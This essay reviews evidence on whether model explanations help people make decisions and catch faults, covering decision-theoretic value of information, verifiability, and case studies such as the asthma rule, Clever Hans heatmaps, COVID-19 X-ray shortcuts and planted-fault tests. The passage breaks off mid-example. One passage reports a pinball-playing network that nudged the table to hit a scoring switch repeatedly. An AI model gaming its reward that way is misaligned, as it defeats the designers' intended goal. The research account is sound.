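Interpretable models are at a greater disadvantage with raw data such as images. A short rule list about pixels would be useless, because a single pixel, unlike a blood pressure reading, means nothing on its own. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) notes that neural networks greatly outperform other methods on standard image and language benchmarks, and that the studies in which models first matched medical experts at diagnosis from images all used neural networks.

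Grote nevertheless defends interpretable models in medicine, on certain conditions. He distinguishes strong interpretability, which means using a simple model such as a decision tree, from moderate interpretability, which means building readable parts into a neural network. He doubts that simple models can replace the best neural networks for diagnosis from images, and is more hopeful about networks with readable parts.

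BagNet evaluates small patches of an image separately and combines the results with a simple linear rule. It came close to the best networks on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Users can see exactly how much each patch contributed, although a neural network still evaluates the patches. Rudin describes another design that compares parts of an image with learned examples, such as a bird's head with a typical sparrow's head. She reports that networks with this design were about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from.

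A team including Rudin later built a model that judges whether breast lesions are malignant by comparing them with examples. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, radiologists scored 0.91 and the model about 0.84. Grote points out that it is unclear how an unconstrained network would have compared, so the study doesn't show how much making the model interpretable affected its performance.

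Grote bases his defence partly on how models behave outside the benchmark. An eye-disease model that had outperformed specialists during its development could not grade many images from a clinic in Thailand because of poor lighting. Grote expects models that use medical knowledge to be more stable, and would accept somewhat lower scores for that stability. But he treats the claim that interpretability does not reduce accuracy as an empirical one that better opaque models could refute. He also wants evidence that interpretable models reduce doctors' diagnostic errors.

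### How many errors people would have to correct

Suppose an opaque model is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and an interpretable one in 880. People who always follow the opaque model make 900 correct decisions. People who use the interpretable model may override it, correcting some of its 120 errors but also introducing new ones. They do better than the opaque model only if they correct at least 21 more errors than they introduce.

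| Errors corrected (of 120) | Right answers spoiled (of 880) | Net gain | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 30 | 910 |
| 30 | 9 | 21 | 901 |
| 30 | 18 | 12 | 892 |
| 60 | 18 | 42 | 922 |

Even a low rate of mistaken overrides matters, because the model is right far more often than it is wrong. In the second row, people wrongly override about 1% of the model's right answers and end up slightly more accurate than the model alone. In the third, they wrongly override about 2% and end up less accurate, even though they catch a quarter of the model's errors.

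The interpretable model requires a larger gain from human correction if people can also correct the opaque model. A doctor may know something about a patient that is missing from the records, and can use it without understanding the model. If such knowledge produced a net gain of 10 with the opaque model, users of the interpretable model would need a net gain of at least 31. If the two models are equally accurate, as Rudin reports for the credit competition, any advantage in correcting errors is enough to favor the interpretable model.

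These totals count all mistakes equally. If a missed cancer does more harm than a false alarm, the comparison has to give more weight to correcting a missed cancer.

Benchmarks score models without anyone using them, so they can supply the 900 and the 880 but cannot show whether people would make the extra corrections. Grote cites an experiment in which people found it hard to spot glitches even in quite simple interpretable models.

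## What decision theory says about when an explanation can help

Whether people correct enough of a model's errors depends partly on whether its explanations give them useful information. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, offers a way to calculate how much a piece of information could improve a decision. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Hullman, Guo and Ustun (2025; revised as Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2026) use it to evaluate explanations of machine learning models. They complain that researchers often propose explanation methods without naming a decision the methods should improve.

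### The value of information

Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient for a disease. The state, s, is whether the patient has the disease, which the doctor doesn't know. The actions, a, are to treat or not to treat. The utility, u(a, s), is a score for taking that action in that state. Treating a sick patient scores 10 points, treating a healthy one scores −5, and not treating scores 0. A signal, V, is anything the doctor sees before choosing, such as test results, a model's prediction or an explanation.

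An ideal reasoner knows how often each signal occurs with each state. On seeing a signal, it works out the probability of each state and takes the action with the highest expected utility. Its average score is

R(V) = E_v [ max_a E( u(a, s) | V = v ) ].

The inner E averages over possible states given the signal v, and the outer E averages over signals. With no signal, the ideal reasoner must take the same action every time, and the best it can score is R(∅) = max_a E[u(a, s)]. The value of information is R(V) − R(∅). It can't be negative, because an ideal reasoner can ignore a useless signal.

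In the example, 100 patients have taken two tests, A and B, and a model flags some of them as high risk.

| Test results | Patients | Have the disease | Model's prediction | Points if the doctor treats them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A positive, B negative | 20 | 14 | High risk | 140 − 30 = 110 |
| A negative, B positive | 20 | 4 | High risk | 40 − 80 = −40 |
| Both negative | 60 | 2 | Low risk | 20 − 290 = −270 |

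Without any signal, the best policy is to treat nobody, which scores 0. With the test results, the best policy is to treat the 20 patients who are positive on A, which scores 110, so the test results are worth 1.1 points per patient. The model's prediction alone is worth 0.7 points per patient, because treating all 40 flagged patients scores 110 − 40 = 70.

The best policy still treats six healthy people. Decision theory does not count this as bad judgement, because the doctor saw nothing that distinguished those six from the other 14. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* makes a related criticism of the usual definitions of overreliance and underreliance. If a model gives the same advice about two borrowers with identical records and only one repays, those definitions make following the advice right in one case and wrong in the other.

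### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing

Now suppose that software adds an explanation to each high-risk flag, naming the test that caused it. Let X be the inputs, Ŷ the prediction, and Z an explanation computed only from those two. Proposition 1 of Hullman and colleagues' revised paper states that

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ).

A fixed procedure computes the explanation Z from X and Ŷ, so for given x and ŷ, the explanation is the same whether or not the patient is sick. This means that p(z | x, ŷ, s) does not depend on s, and by Bayes' rule, p(s | x, ŷ, z) = p(s | x, ŷ). The ideal reasoner therefore assigns the same probabilities with or without the explanation, chooses the same action and gets the same score. The result also holds for explanation methods that include a random step, if the randomness is unrelated to the state.

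Hullman and colleagues derive the result from a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that processing a signal can't make it more useful for any decision. The data processing inequality, a close counterpart in information theory, means that processing can't "create information out of thin air" (*Divergence, Entropy, Information*, 2017).

The same reasoning applies to the prediction, which the model also computes from the inputs. An ideal reasoner with the test results would gain nothing from the model. Predictions can still be useful to doctors, and the proposition doesn't rule out that explanations can be too. It shows that any benefit must come from differences between real people and the ideal reasoner, or from information in the explanation that is new to them. For example, a lender's model may use bank records that the loan officer has not seen, so an attribution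 that mentions missed payments would reveal a new fact.

### Who can gain

An ideal reasoner knows how every combination of inputs relates to the outcome, but nobody knows this for the million pixels of a scan. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an intercepted message in code, which already contains the enemy's plans but is useless until someone decrypts it. Processing can therefore create usable information for a reasoner with limited computing power.

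Suppose a hurried doctor sees the model's flags but does not read the test results. Without an explanation, the doctor treats all 40 flagged patients and scores 70. If the explanation shows which test caused each flag, and the doctor knows that test B often gives false alarms, the doctor treats only the 20 patients flagged because of test A and scores 110.

The gain depends on what the doctor knows about the tests. A doctor with no opinion about A and B can't use the explanation. One who wrongly trusts B more than A might treat only the patients flagged because of B and score −40, which is 110 points worse than with the flag alone. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) concludes that even an explanation that is faithful to the model may not help people see when the model is wrong unless it connects with their own intuitions about the task.

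*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that explanations replace work people could do themselves. Raters judged whether a language model's answers to competition mathematics problems were correct. Other language models, when not allowed to reason first, judged 55.0% of answers correctly from the answer alone and 84.8% with the written rationale. When allowed to reason first, they judged 85.0% correctly without the rationale. The 55.0% is artificially low because the researchers chose problems on which snap judgements were wrong about half the time. Nineteen undergraduates judged 83.6% correctly from the answer alone and 80.9% with the rationale, a difference too small to mean much in so small a group.

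People may also be influenced by a signal that adds nothing. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) study people who treat a model's recommendation as independent of their own evidence when both draw on the same facts. Suppose a patient's odds of having a disease are 1 to 9, and a test result triples them to 1 to 3. That is a probability of 25%, below the one-third needed to make treatment worthwhile with the scores used above. If the model's recommendation relies on the same test result and the doctor counts it as new evidence, the doctor's estimate of the odds triples again to 1 to 1, and the doctor treats the patient. Amin and colleagues show that an informative recommendation can make decisions worse in this way. They don't analyse explanations, but an explanation that named the test might prevent the mistake by showing the doctor that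 the evidence was not new.

### Three measures of an explanation's value

Hullman and colleagues define three quantities for evaluating an explanation:

- The theoretical value is R(X) − R(∅), the ideal reasoner's gain from having the inputs. It measures how much useful information there is for an explanation to help people extract.
- The human-complementary value is R(H, X) − R(H), where H is the judgement people make on their own. It measures how much the inputs could add to what people already know.
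- The behavioural value is the average score of real people who see the explanation minus the average score in the prediction-only condition. Only an experiment can measure it, and it may be negative.

They illustrate the first two with house prices. Knowing a house's age, number of bedrooms and building material reduced the ideal reasoner's average error by 24.2 percentage points. When the reasoner also had a person's estimate, those facts reduced the error by only 9 points, so the estimate already reflected much of the same information. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) defines a more general version of the human-complementary value. Researchers can also use it to measure how much people's judgements could add to a model's predictions.

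The theoretical value is the same for every method that computes explanations from the same inputs and prediction. Hullman therefore argues, in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, that researchers should check how much an ideal reasoner would gain from the inputs before they recruit participants. If even an ideal reasoner would gain little, an experiment on that task can't show whether a method of explanation works.

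R(X) limits the score people can reach, not how much they can improve. A doctor who would otherwise treat all 100 patients and score −200 could gain 310 points from an explanation, even though the test results would raise an ideal reasoner's score by only 110.

The ceiling is also hard to estimate for text and images, because every review or scan is unique and a program that memorised each outcome would look like a perfect reasoner. Hullman and colleagues therefore group similar cases and check that the resulting decisions work about as well on data held back from the calculation. Their estimates depend on how well the groups preserve the relevant information.

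### Heatmaps on random words

In their revised paper, Hullman and colleagues re-analysed two earlier experiments. In one, from Lai and Tan's *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or invented. The model classified 87% of the 320 test reviews correctly. Each version of the experiment had 80 participants, who each judged 20 reviews. Unaided participants were right 51.1% of the time, barely better than guessing, and those who saw only the model's prediction were right 61.9% of the time.

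In the re-analysis, heatmaps that shaded the ten words with the most weight in the model raised accuracy by 10 percentage points compared with the prediction alone. Showing two similar reviews, one genuine and one invented, raised it by 8 points, and heatmaps that shaded ten random words raised it by 7.

Randomly chosen words contain no information about whether a prediction is right, so about 70% of the heatmaps' benefit appeared without any such information. Both kinds of heatmap probably helped by making people follow a usually accurate model more often. If people follow the model in a share t of cases, regardless of whether it is right, their accuracy is 0.87t + 0.13(1 − t). Lai and Tan report that participants followed 78.7% of predictions with real heatmaps and 73.4% with random ones. The formula gives accuracies of 71.2% and 67.3%, close to the actual 72.5% and roughly 69%.

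By this calculation, the higher rate at which participants followed predictions with real heatmaps is enough to explain the whole difference in accuracy between real and random heatmaps. There is therefore little support for Lai and Tan's interpretation of the higher rate as a sign that people got useful information from real heatmaps. Participants followed right predictions more often than wrong ones in every version, but with real heatmaps the difference was not statistically significant.

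Simply stating that the model was about 87% accurate did slightly better than any explanation, at 74.6%. Participants also followed the model more when the researchers falsely stated that it was right only half the time. Comparing explanations with predictions alone therefore can't by itself show that people used an explanation's content. Researchers also need a group that sees a meaningless explanation, as drug trials need a placebo group.

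In the other experiment, Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge whether reviews were favourable. The re-analysis found gains near zero. People can usually tell this from reading a review themselves, so highlighted words may have added little.

### Whether people must be able to check the answer

Fok and Weld offer a simpler account, in which an explanation improves a decision to the extent that it lets a person verify the model's answer. In their main example, a model predicts whether there is a way through a maze and explains a positive answer by drawing the path. Checking the path is quick, even when finding it would take a long search. The person can accept the answers that pass the check and spend time only on the other mazes, so the person and model together may do better than either alone, even if the model is less accurate.

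The check can only confirm that there is a way through, because a path that runs into a wall doesn't rule out another. If the task is to find the nearest of three exits, seeing the path to just one isn't enough, because the person can't compare it with the others. Fok and Weld predict that showing the shortest path to each exit would help. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes more generally that software should present evidence for and against each option instead of defending a recommendation.

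Most decisions are harder to check than the solution to a maze. Nobody can verify from a list of influential facts that a prisoner will reoffend, because that depends partly on chance and future events. An explanation can also be plausible when the model's answer is wrong, or bad when the answer is right. For a single decision, Fok and Weld think it largely doesn't matter whether an explanation is faithful to how the model reached its answer. A path that leads out of a maze is correct even if the model found its answer another way.

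Fok and Weld support the thesis with 29 results from published experiments. In all five cases where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people and the model together did better than either alone. Of the other 24 results, 21 showed no such benefit. The other three did, but people did as well when given only the prediction and the model's confidence. The pattern fits the thesis closely, but it is not an independent test, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were public.

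Hullman and colleagues object that people who know something about the task can benefit from an explanation that doesn't verify the answer. For example, when the hurried doctor learns that a flag came from test A, the probability of disease rises from 45% to 70%. This leads to better treatment, even though it doesn't establish that any particular patient is sick. In their view, only someone with no relevant knowledge needs an explanation that directly indicates how likely the prediction is to be right.

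The objection is correct about what is possible, and Fok and Weld partly accept it. They describe verifiability as a matter of degree, and agree that a heatmap could expose a bad diagnosis of lung cancer by highlighting something outside the lung. But if every clue about an answer's correctness counts as partial verification, their thesis is almost true by definition. The narrower claim that explanations help most when checking an answer is much easier than finding it still stands. Hullman and colleagues show that weaker clues could help too, but neither experiment they re-analysed gives clear evidence that such clues did.

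Some answers are hard to check without facts from elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues used language models as raters and found that adding the results of an outside fact check helped them detect errors, while rewording a model's rationales or adding well-calibrated expressions of confidence did not. For mathematics, comparing several attempts at the same problem and pointing out where they disagreed also helped. More accurate models did not produce rationales that were easier to check. After one model was trained further to produce answers that people prefer, the raters caught 60.2% of its least obvious errors, down from 71.7%.

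Studies with people also suggest that access to sources matters. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large experiment in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while citations of sources were associated with less overreliance. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), both retrieved passages and explanations helped people check answers more efficiently and no less accurately, but explanations also increased reliance on the model. Proposition 1 does not cover a cited document that the reader has not seen, because nobody could compute its contents from the question and the answer.

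### Decisions about the model itself

Proposition 1 concerns someone who knows the inputs and prediction for a case and wants to know its outcome. A developer deciding whether to release a model may instead want to know, for example, how often it will be wrong at a new hospital. Suppose two models make identical predictions on 1,000 test images of skin, but one relies on the lesions and the other on doctors' ink marks. Even an ideal reasoner, given only those images and predictions, could not tell which model relies on the ink. A faithful heatmap could reveal this, and so would not be redundant, because it depends on how the model works as well as on its inputs and outputs.

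Hullman and colleagues also treat debugging and auditing as decision problems, and their revised paper includes a simulated audit. Hullman argues that the ceiling on performance applies there because explanations are functions of the model. This is true for an ideal reasoner who has all the model's parameters and can work out everything that follows from them. Human auditors can't work all of that out even when they have the parameters, so an explanation could still help them discover something they would otherwise miss.

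## Faults found by examining models: case reports and tests with planted faults

The usual evidence that explanations help people judge a model comes from a few cases in which researchers examined a model with a good test score and found that it relied on something irrelevant or dangerous. Researchers have also planted faults in models to check whether explanations reveal them.

### Asthma and pneumonia

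In the mid-1990s, a project across several institutions trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one data set they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random one who survived. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the team nevertheless chose logistic regression.

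Another method in the project learned readable rules, including the pattern in Lipton's example, that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Asthmatic patients in the records did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that sent them home because of their low predicted risk would have denied them the treatment that kept it low.

The team found this fault by reading the rules, not by examining a neural network, and inferred that the networks, trained on the same kind of records, must have learned it too. They knew how to fix it, for example by retraining the networks without asthma as an input, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else was wrong with them. If pregnant women also received extra care, for instance, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The logistic regression had the asthma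 fault as well, but the team could correct it by changing one weight.

Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model, with some terms for pairs of inputs, on records of 14,199 patients from the project. Its AUC was about 0.86, compared with 0.84 for logistic regression and 0.85 for random forests, so on these data the readable model was no less accurate. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspect the same cause. A user can delete such a term or redraw its curve by hand.

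An ordinary test on new patients would not have exposed the asthma rule, because the rule predicts correctly at any hospital where doctors treat asthma aggressively. A doctor could have found it without reading the model, by entering the same patient with and without asthma and comparing the two predictions, but only after thinking to check asthma. The readable model showed every term, though the doctor still needed medical knowledge to recognise which ones were dangerous.

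Whether the rule is a fault depends on the decision the model is used for. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) says the unrepaired model is good for health insurers, who want to know what will happen under existing care, but needs repair before it guides treatment. The case shows that a dangerous pattern was present, but not that patients did better with logistic regression, which ranked them less accurately.

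### Huskies and wolves

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) planted another widely cited fault to test LIME, their new method for explaining single predictions. LIME varies the input, records the model's outputs and fits a simple model to them. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

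Ribeiro and colleagues showed 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning ten predictions from a classifier that labeled photos as wolves or huskies. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. Before seeing any explanations, ten students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned the snow or background as something it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations of the same predictions, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

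The study had no comparison group that looked at the photographs again without explanations, so some of the change may have come from the second look. Nearly half of the students already suspected that the model was relying on the snow, and testing it on a few more photographs of huskies in snow would have confirmed this.

A more informative experiment in the same paper used a classifier that sorted messages from online discussion groups into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It classified about 94% of held-out messages correctly. LIME's explanations highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. Ribeiro and colleagues made a second version of the classifier by removing many such words by hand, then tested both versions on web pages about the two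 subjects.

| | Accuracy on held-out messages | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned classifier | 88.6% | 69.0% |

A developer choosing by test score would have picked the worse classifier. Most people recruited online, who had no expertise in machine learning, picked the better one after comparing explanations. Other recruits improved the original classifier by marking words for deletion in three rounds, which took about eleven minutes in total. Testing on the web pages would have exposed the fault without any explanation, but would not have shown which words to delete.

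### Horses, aeroplanes and pinball

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a fault that nobody had planted. They compared two models that both scored well on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. They made heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through a model to divide its output among the pixels. When the neural network recognised a horse, the heatmap highlighted the horse and rider. For the other model, an older type of classifier, it highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source.

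The researchers checked this by editing photographs. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older model's recognition of horses but left the network's almost unchanged. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older model's answer changed from "car" to "horse". Lee and colleagues require this kind of check, one that could have proved the explanation wrong.

Knowing about horses would not have helped anyone find the tag, and neither would testing on more photographs from the same source. Testing on photographs from elsewhere would have lowered the score without identifying the cause. But these were benchmark models, so no decision about releasing a product depended on the discovery.

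The neural network had looked sound, but it also had a fault. Its developers had padded photographs to make them square, and the network had learned to use the padding around aeroplanes, which was mostly plain blue. People had inspected heatmaps for all 20 kinds of object without noticing this. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the fault only when a program sorted the heatmaps into groups and they examined an unusual group of aeroplanes. Changing the padding then strongly affected the network's output.

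They also examined a network that played a pinball video game better than people do. Its heatmaps did not highlight the flippers, which prompted the researchers to watch the games. They saw that the network nudged the table so that the ball crossed a scoring switch repeatedly. Anyone watching could have seen this without the heatmaps.

### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported models that detected COVID-19 accurately from chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks the same way. The 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between these sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

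The first sign of a problem was that the networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from an outside source, the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler models did no better, so the networks' complexity did not explain the loss. The loss also remained when the researchers counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

Heatmaps then helped identify the cause. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often the image edges, arrows, or the markers that label the left or right side of the body. DeGrave and colleagues swapped these markers between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose for the negative image and fell for the positive one, and they changed more than after swapping random patches of the same size.

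So far, the explanations had only added detail about a fault that testing had already found. A stronger reason to examine the networks is that some shortcuts also work in new hospitals. Networks could identify a patient's sex from an X-ray, and did so equally well on data from elsewhere. If more men than women have the disease in both places, a network that recognises men will beat chance in both without detecting any disease. A good result in Spain would therefore not have shown that the networks relied on real signs of disease. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19.

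They also conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using such models in clinics, which goes further than their evidence. Someone who knew how the images had been collected could have predicted the problem, and the researchers ask hospitals to publish more of this information. Shortcuts can also be found without explaining a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that check a data set for one property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate positive from negative cases, a diagnostic model could use that property as a shortcut. This method requires someone to think of each property to check. In that study, the researchers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in one public collection assembled by computer scientists, but found neither in three collections curated by medical professionals.

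### A bias found by checking outcomes

Yoon and colleagues mention racial bias in a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Explanations would probably not have revealed this bias. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, compared the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with the patients' health. At the score that automatically qualified a patient, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. In a simulation that replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients until the gap closed, the Black share of those who qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

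The algorithm did not use race. It predicted medical costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of illnesses, which the researchers attribute to barriers to care and to how the health system treats Black patients. Accurate cost predictions therefore understated how ill Black patients were.

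A feature attribution for one of these patients might have listed diagnoses, medicines and past costs, all plausible signs of need. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing the scores with an outcome that the developers had not chosen. Knowing that the algorithm's target was cost then helped them explain the bias and suggested a repair. When they trained new models on the same data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group if the target was cost and 26.7% if it was chronic illness.

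Of these cases, this one came closest to changing a product in use. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in the records of more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted both cost and health. By one measure, this version removed most of the bias.

Plain testing has exposed shortcuts in language models too. Lee and colleagues recount how researchers found that models that judge whether one sentence follows from another could often answer correctly when shown only one of the two.

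### What the cases leave out

Researchers publish cases like these because they found a fault. Suppose auditors examine 200 models, of which 20 rely on a shortcut. They catch 12 of the 20 and wrongly flag 45 of the 180 sound models. They have missed eight faults, and 45 of the 57 models they flagged (79%) are sound. Twelve papers about the successes would leave out these errors and look like strong evidence for examining models. The aeroplane padding is a rare published miss, and it came to light only because the same team tried another method. To estimate how often explanations miss faults or raise false alarms, researchers need models whose faults they already know.

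### Scrambling the model

An explanation of a model should change when the model changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps do this by replacing a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputing the heatmaps. They also compared heatmaps from networks trained on correctly labelled images with heatmaps from networks trained on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise.

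The simplest heatmaps show the gradient, which is how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. These heatmaps changed a great deal in both tests. Heatmaps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the gradient, stayed almost the same even when every parameter was random. They still looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects, as an edge-detecting program does without any model.

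Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies each pixel's total by that pixel's difference from the blank image. After the researchers scrambled the network's top layers, the scores no longer matched the originals on which pixels counted for or against the answer. But the outline of a bird remained visible, because the multiplication carries it over from the image regardless of what the network has learned. Someone judging by eye could have mistaken the result for a real explanation.

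A heatmap can pass these tests and still mark the wrong pixels. It is also unclear how much a failure proves. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result depends partly on the task, giving examples where guided backpropagation does as well as the plain gradient. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes an image model with heatmaps built in. After scrambling, its ranking of image regions bore little resemblance to the original, though a second measure showed somewhat more similarity.

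### Planting bugs

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested which kinds of faults heatmaps can reveal. They pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. The network could tell skies from forests with 97% accuracy in pictures with no animal, so it had learned to use the background as a shortcut. The heatmaps from all 15 attribution methods they tried gave weight to the background.

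The methods did worse with other faults. When the researchers mislabelled 10% of the training images, the heatmap for a mislabelled image looked much like the one from a network that had learned the correct label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means identical. Some heatmaps also looked normal when a network received images unlike its training data, such as pictures of clothes when it had been trained on ordinary photographs.

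The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw photographs, predictions and heatmaps, and rated how likely they were to recommend each model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median ratings with the three heatmap methods were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model and 2, 2 and 3 for one with a background shortcut. Most participants noticed that the shortcut model's heatmaps did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended it anyway.

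Participants rejected models trained on mislabelled data or with scrambled parameters more firmly, mainly because the predictions were visibly wrong. People who can recognise a dog's breed can spot a wrong answer without a heatmap. Adebayo and colleagues note that participants might rely more on heatmaps in a task they know nothing about.

### A shortcut nobody suspects

Auditors usually don't know where to look for a fault, as the researchers did in the test with birds and dogs. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this harder problem in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They planted a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background in the training images for one answer. They called a network faulty if adding the planted signal to other images switched its prediction to that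 answer more than 85% of the time, and sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

For images with the tag, they compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marked only the tag. The table gives the similarity for the faulty network first, then for the sound network. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over several noisy copies of an image.

| Heatmap method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog breeds |
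|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

An auditor who suspects the tag will see it highlighted in the faulty network's heatmaps. But heatmaps like these would also raise many false alarms, because they highlighted the tag in the sound networks too, often almost as strongly, although it hardly affected those networks' predictions. For dog breeds, the plain gradient highlighted the tag more in the sound network than in the faulty one.

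If none of the auditor's images has a tag, no heatmap can point to it. To check whether the faulty network's heatmaps would look odd in some other way, the researchers compared them with the sound network's heatmaps for the same untagged images. With guided backpropagation the similarity was between 0.64 and 0.75, so there was little to notice. With the other three methods it was only 0.32 to 0.42, so the heatmaps did differ, but an auditor has no sound network to compare with the faulty one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods reliably exposes an unknown shortcut. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) measures the same ability differently and argues that some explanations may be effective.

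The 2022 study also tested TCAV, a method in which the user supplies examples of a concept and the software estimates how much the model's predictions depend on that concept. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied examples of them, and it was less prone to false alarms than heatmaps. It can't detect a concept that nobody has thought to supply. Both TCAV and the heatmaps had trouble detecting the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

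Finally, 200 people rated dog-breed models on the same five-point scale, about half of them with experience of training a model. The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts and did not warn the other. These were the median ratings:

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
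| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who saw only predictions rated the faulty model at least as highly as the sound one. Explanations lowered the faulty model's rating, but only to 3, the midpoint of the scale, when participants had no warning. A tester who gives a 3 might order further checks or might release the model. The median rating fell below 3 only when participants had both a warning and TCAV scores.

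### Disagreement between methods

Two explanations of the same model can also conflict. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Leblanc, 2023) cites large discrepancies between two common measures of an input's importance, even for a simple linear model with few inputs. Both are the increase in the model's errors, one after shuffling the input's values among the cases and the other after removing the input and retraining the model.

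Shuffling an input's values shows how much the current model relies on that input, while removing the input and retraining shows whether a replacement model would need it. Suppose a model predicts house prices from floor area and ignores the number of rooms, which adds almost nothing once the area is known. Shuffling the areas ruins its predictions, but a new model trained without area uses the number of rooms and does nearly as well. An auditor who wants to know whether a lender's current model relies on postcode should therefore shuffle the postcodes.

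Other disagreements arise because one method is less accurate, which researchers can check on models whose workings they know. Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple classifiers that used at most ten words per prediction. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words, while an older method based on gradients found far fewer. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) ranked methods with a new set of faithfulness tests, then tried the methods on an image model with a planted shortcut. A variant of integrated gradients that averages over noisy copies of the input and squares the result beat the ordinary version both times. This makes it a better candidate for finding shortcuts, but nobody in the study used it to find one.

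### A limit on what attribution scores can tell

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some failures are unavoidable for methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores for a case add up to the difference between the model's output for that case and a baseline, such as its output for a reference case. It is linear if, when a model is the sum of two others, the model's scores are the sums of theirs.

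An invented example shows the problem. Two models predict a patient's risk of a complication from a single input, the dose of a drug. The patient takes 50 mg, and the reference case is a dose of zero.

| Dose | Risk in model P | Risk in model Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 mg (reference) | 10% | 10% |
| 50 mg (this patient) | 30% | 30% |
| 60 mg | 34% | 22% |

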